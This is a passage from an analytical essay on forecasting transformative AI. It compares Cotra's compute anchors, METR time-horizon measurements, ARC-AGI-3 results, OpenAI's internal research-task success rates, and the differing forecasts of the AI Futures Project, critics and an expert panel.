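The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If efficiency instead rose 60-fold a year for the two years from 2023, the figure is about 5 × 10³¹, which already exceeds the short-horizon anchor. There may be no single yearly rate, because the reduction in compute depends on which ability one measures.

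Hobbhahn had noticed a related weakness in 2022. Cotra gave wide ranges for the computing requirement but single values for the rates of improvement, so her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. If she had also used a range for the rate of algorithmic progress, the model would have shown how much the forecast depended on it.

### Evidence for the trend or for the anchors?

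Alexander thinks the anchors did well because they match how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it seems to have left to go. The high and low ones cancel out, and keeping only the medium horizon would hardly change the forecast. He adds that when Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030, close to what many people now expect.

Crox's changes to the growth rates alone moved the forecast date at which AI could do all economically valuable work from 2040 to late 2034. He also lowered the computation required from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, which brought the date to about 2030. He got the lower figure by estimating how much AI research the models of 2024 could already do and extrapolating from there. Because he based the new requirement on existing AI systems, his result is weak evidence for one based on brains.

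Recent progress in AI makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible, although Alexander says it rules that anchor out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are moving on to tasks that take hours. That argument uses the length of the tasks a system can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience in each data point during training. Language models learn largely by predicting the next piece of text, a horizon of about a second, and some can now complete tasks that last hours. This suggests that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer tasks, as the short-horizon hypothesis requires.

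Fast growth also makes it hard to tell the anchors apart by their dates. If computation grows 3.6 times a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the forecast by 1.8 years. At 10.7 times a year, the same error moves it by just under one year. The short and long horizons differ by a factor of ten million in computation, but their dates differ by only seven years at the faster rate. A forecaster with a poor theory of what intelligence requires could therefore still give a reasonable date.

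Developments since 2020 have confirmed that more computation and better algorithms keep producing more capable systems, and that developers are willing to pay for them. Cotra deserves credit for building a forecast on that trend when many people doubted it. But the trend is little evidence of how much computation transformative AI would need. If effective computation grows 10.7 times a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach the short-horizon median around the middle of 2027 and the medium-horizon median in late 2030. Transformative AI in 2030 would fit Cotra's favourite anchor, but it would fit equally well with any other theory, biological or not, that put the requirement near 10³⁴ FLOP.

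## How much of human ability machines have reproduced

The amount of computation used to train an AI system cannot show how close the system is to human ability, so researchers also test what it can do. By late 2026, AI had *partially reproduced* human intelligence, meaning that it matched humans on some of the tasks that make up intelligence, or by some standards, but fell short on others. Solar panels partially reproduce leaves in the same sense, because a panel converts more of the energy in sunlight than a leaf does but cannot grow.

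### Why no single percentage describes the gap

Suppose a job consists of eight tasks that take half an hour each and two that take eight hours each, and a machine can do only the short ones. It can do 80% of the tasks, but those take only 4 of the 20 hours, or 20% of the time. If every project needs all ten tasks, the machine can finish 0% of projects on its own. All three percentages are correct, and none is a better measure than the others of how much of the job the machine has reproduced.

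Test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much of the gap to human ability remains. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no interval scale, meaning one on which every step is the same size, like degrees Celsius on a thermometer. Going from 80% to 90% on a test might take a small improvement or a large one.

An average is even less informative because current systems are so uneven. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same newsletter called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. No person has this mixture of abilities at any age, which is why Benson-Tilsen objects in *Bioanchors 2* to comparing AI with a growing child or a student nearly ready for research. He notes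 that synthetic cells likewise have a mixture of abilities that no natural bacterium has.

### The four standards applied to AI

By the standard of *same result*, machines have matched or passed people at many tasks whose results a computer can check, including much of mathematics and programming, but not at tasks that depend on judgement or on handling objects.

Whether AI has the *same efficiency* as a person depends on what is counted, as it did for ammonia. On one set of puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than people, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But language models need vastly more text than a child to learn a language, and running them can be expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that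 comes to $600,000 a year, and the company still needs the researcher. A person can stand three bottles upright in a few seconds. In the experiment where GPT-6 Astra used robot arms to do this, Laurente-Ticong reports an average processing cost of $164 per attempt with the original controls and about $13 with better ones.

AI does worse under the *same operating conditions* as people, who often have to work from vague instructions and notice their own mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents' apparently finished work can contain errors that take people substantial effort to correct. Consistency is also a problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) repeats OpenAI's figures for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which answered 62.5% of a set of questions about real spreadsheets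 and reports correctly on all five attempts, so an employer who needs the right answer every time could not rely on it for the other 37.5%.

AI is furthest from having the *same breadth* of ability as a person. One adult can write a report, load a dishwasher and look after a toddler. In the simulated-robot test described earlier, researchers also gave the nine models a dish and told them it was fragile, but seven broke it at least once.

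### How long a task can AI complete?

The most widely quoted measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to its summary of the paper, METR measured task length because agents seemed to fail more often at stringing many actions together than at any single step.

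To find the horizon, METR has people with relevant expertise do a set of software and reasoning tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to each model. It then fits a curve of this kind to the results:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

*P* is the probability that the model completes a task, *t* is the time a person needs for it, and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. The number *b* controls how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 60 minutes and *b* is 1, the model completes 67% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only 15 minutes, so a model with a one-hour 50% horizon cannot be expected to reliably complete an hour's work.

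In 2026 the best models began to exceed what METR's tasks could reliably measure. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, when the record was about five. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored about 12 hours, and in March Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too low. She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. The same month, METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed those of older models less. Later in the spring, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* described any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with the existing tasks, a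 level Claude Mythos Preview had just reached.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If horizons double every four months, an error of 2.3 times would move a forecast date by only about five months. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might distort the doubling time.

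Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found a different weakness. Even on this carefully built scale, equal steps do not always represent equal progress. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

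*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rated the newest models' test designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

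### Learning an unfamiliar game

METR's tasks mostly call for skills that models could have learned in training. ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is meant to test how well a system learns something new. The games come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a player has to explore, work out how the game responds, infer the goal, and plan a way to reach it. People can solve all of the games.

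In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%, although OpenAI credited a version of it with settling a long-standing open problem in mathematics. In September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them.

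Memory had a large effect on earlier models too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats 62.7% as the result that the benchmark supports. That is the right figure for comparing models under the same conditions, but less clearly the right one for comparing AI with people. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and nobody would test them by erasing that memory and leaving them only their notes. The system with the better memory solved nearly everything, and that result also counts as evidence of what engineers can build.

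By 20 November, ARC Prize's results table listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%. The same table lists GPT-6 Astra at 99.95%, so these scores are not comparable with the 62.7%. They show that ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate the best systems. It still separates weaker ones, in surprising ways. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the previous version of the test and 2.55% on this one.

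ARC Prize said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. ARC Prize's games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect, and real work is seldom like that.

### Research work inside OpenAI

OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete its researchers' own tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate doubled on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and it rose even faster on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates can be roughly converted into time horizons by treating the two ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, and fitting the type of curve METR uses to each month's rates.

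| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is slightly slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March, so agents got much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones. The 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, so they are only rough.

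In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. For real work, he puts it at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam accepts that exponential growth can close such gaps quickly, since a factor of 33 is only five doublings. But he mainly argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

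Part of the gap comes from how METR defines task length. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who already knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's figures are also limited because the company is assessing its own product, its success rates are estimates, and researchers choose which tasks to give an agent. If researchers assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the figures will understate the improvement.

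Success also depended heavily on the type of work, so a single time horizon for "research" averages over large differences. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

### Extrapolating the trend

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, expects measured progress to continue and then accelerate as AI does more of the research. In November 2026 its forecasters said that a *superhuman AI researcher*, which can take over AI research, would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that *top-expert-dominating AI*, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, as moving his median for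 the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027, though Mowshowitz thinks it is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027.

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November, changed their minds most. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although people still directed the research.

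This evidence is important but has two weaknesses. The rate comes from an index of benchmark scores, so "1.9 times as fast" holds only if each point on the index represents the same amount of progress, an assumption Lewis rejects. The cause is also disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because Anthropic had METR remove some of the most compelling evidence from the published report.

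The choice of trend also matters a lot. The next table extends three of the trends at a constant rate until AI can do tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours).

| Trend | Starting point | Growth | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 16 hours, early 2026 | Doubling every four months | mid-2028 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% success | 2.2 hours, October 2026 | Doubling every five months | late 2030 |
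| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% success | 16 minutes, October 2026 | 29% in seven months | about 2047 |

The last date is too uncertain to treat as a forecast, since it depends on a small change between two rough estimates. The table shows that "the trend" means little unless a forecaster specifies the tasks and the success rate. AI Futures has reason to expect earlier dates than any of these straight-line projections give, because faster research would shorten the doubling time.

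### The view that something essential is missing

Benson-Tilsen thinks trend forecasters have no idea how far current systems are from AGI, by which he means roughly a system powerful enough to control the future, far beyond an excellent office worker. In his view, a mind depends on a large body of ideas that evolution found but people haven't, and nobody knows how many of them current systems contain. Trend charts measure the speed of progress in units that may have little to do with those ideas. He gives no date for AGI and says nobody knows whether it will come soon or late.

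As in his example of the droplet that processes fructose, he is unimpressed when AI passes a test that its critics thought it couldn't pass. A commenter on his essay compares this to attempts to define what makes people different from other animals. Scholars proposed using tools, then making tools, then using tools to make other tools, but biologists found some animals that did each of these. People really are different, but none of the proposals identified the essential feature.

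This position is weak because almost no result could refute it. ARC-AGI-3 tested abilities that leading models plainly lacked, but their scores rose from low to nearly perfect within months. A critic can say that the test missed the essential ability, but after enough tests have failed in this way, it becomes more likely that no single ability is missing. A forecaster cannot work out from the commenter's comparison how many failures are enough.

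Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that text carries too little information about the physical world, and that a machine needs to learn a model of how the world responds to its actions so that it can plan. Unlike Benson-Tilsen, who says that nobody knows what is missing, LeCun has a view about what kind of system researchers need instead.

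The evidence on LeCun's claim is mixed. He would expect language models to have trouble with dishes and laundry, as they do. He would not expect their success at ARC-AGI-3, because its games require a player to build a model of an unfamiliar world and plan with it. However, those worlds are small and perfectly predictable, unlike the physical world, where even a towel can move in many ways that are hard to predict.

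### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The report defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at prediction.

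The condition makes the dates sound earlier than they are. A forecaster who held both of the median expert's views would give only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80%.

The demanding definition explains some of the difference from AI Futures, because AGI is delayed if machines still lag good professionals in even one occupation. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive long before a machine outperformed good professionals at everything from teaching to diplomacy. But the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve. Automating every white-collar job is about as demanding as meeting this definition, and AI Futures gives that a 35–65% chance before 2028.

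The panel also answered before the autumn results, including GPT-6 Astra's scores and METR's report on Anthropic. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's dates are therefore weak evidence against a fast trend on benchmarks, although slower progress on real research tasks gives some reason to still consider them.

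### What the brain still contributes

Forecasters now rely on direct measurement of machines for much of what they once inferred from the brain. In 1978 no machine could hold a conversation, so the brain was the only evidence that a physical system could have general abilities. In 2026 forecasters can measure what machines do and how fast they are improving.

The brain is still the only proof that a physical system can do the things machines have not yet reproduced, such as loading a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen or reliably choosing a good research direction. If LeCun is right that language models cannot acquire these abilities, some other kind of system still can.

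The brain also uses less energy and learns from less data than today's machines, so the amounts they need now are not the lowest possible. Machines can still be useful without matching the brain in either respect.

Evaluators also base their units of measurement on human performance. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and ARC Prize compares a model's actions with those of human players. These units are convenient but can mislead, because a task that takes a person ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as hard for a machine.

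### Results that would favour each view

AI Futures' forecast will be the easiest to check, because it covers the next year or so. The best early sign in its favour would be that the 80% horizon on real research tasks starts to double every few months. Other signs would be that METR's staff start to find AI-designed tests useful, and that OpenAI's success rates at writing difficult code catch up with those at monitoring. The forecast will have failed if people are still choosing and correcting most of the research at the start of 2028, unless companies have slowed down on purpose. They may do so, since Anthropic's chief executive has called for a voluntary slowdown and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have supported it.

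Benson-Tilsen's view would gain support if models kept reaching perfect scores on new tests but barely improved at judgement and unfamiliar real work. It would lose support if models began producing research ideas that experts in many fields found original and useful, without any major new idea about how to train them.

Robots are the most important test of LeCun's view. He would look right if a system trained to predict the physical world learned to handle cloth and dishes from far less data than language models need, and wrong if larger language models learned the same skills without a major change in design.

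Evidence for the panel's later dates would take longer to appear. Machines would keep improving, and might even automate AI research, but they would surpass good professionals in one occupation after another over decades. To look for this pattern, a forecaster could track the occupations where AI does worst, since an average score hides them.
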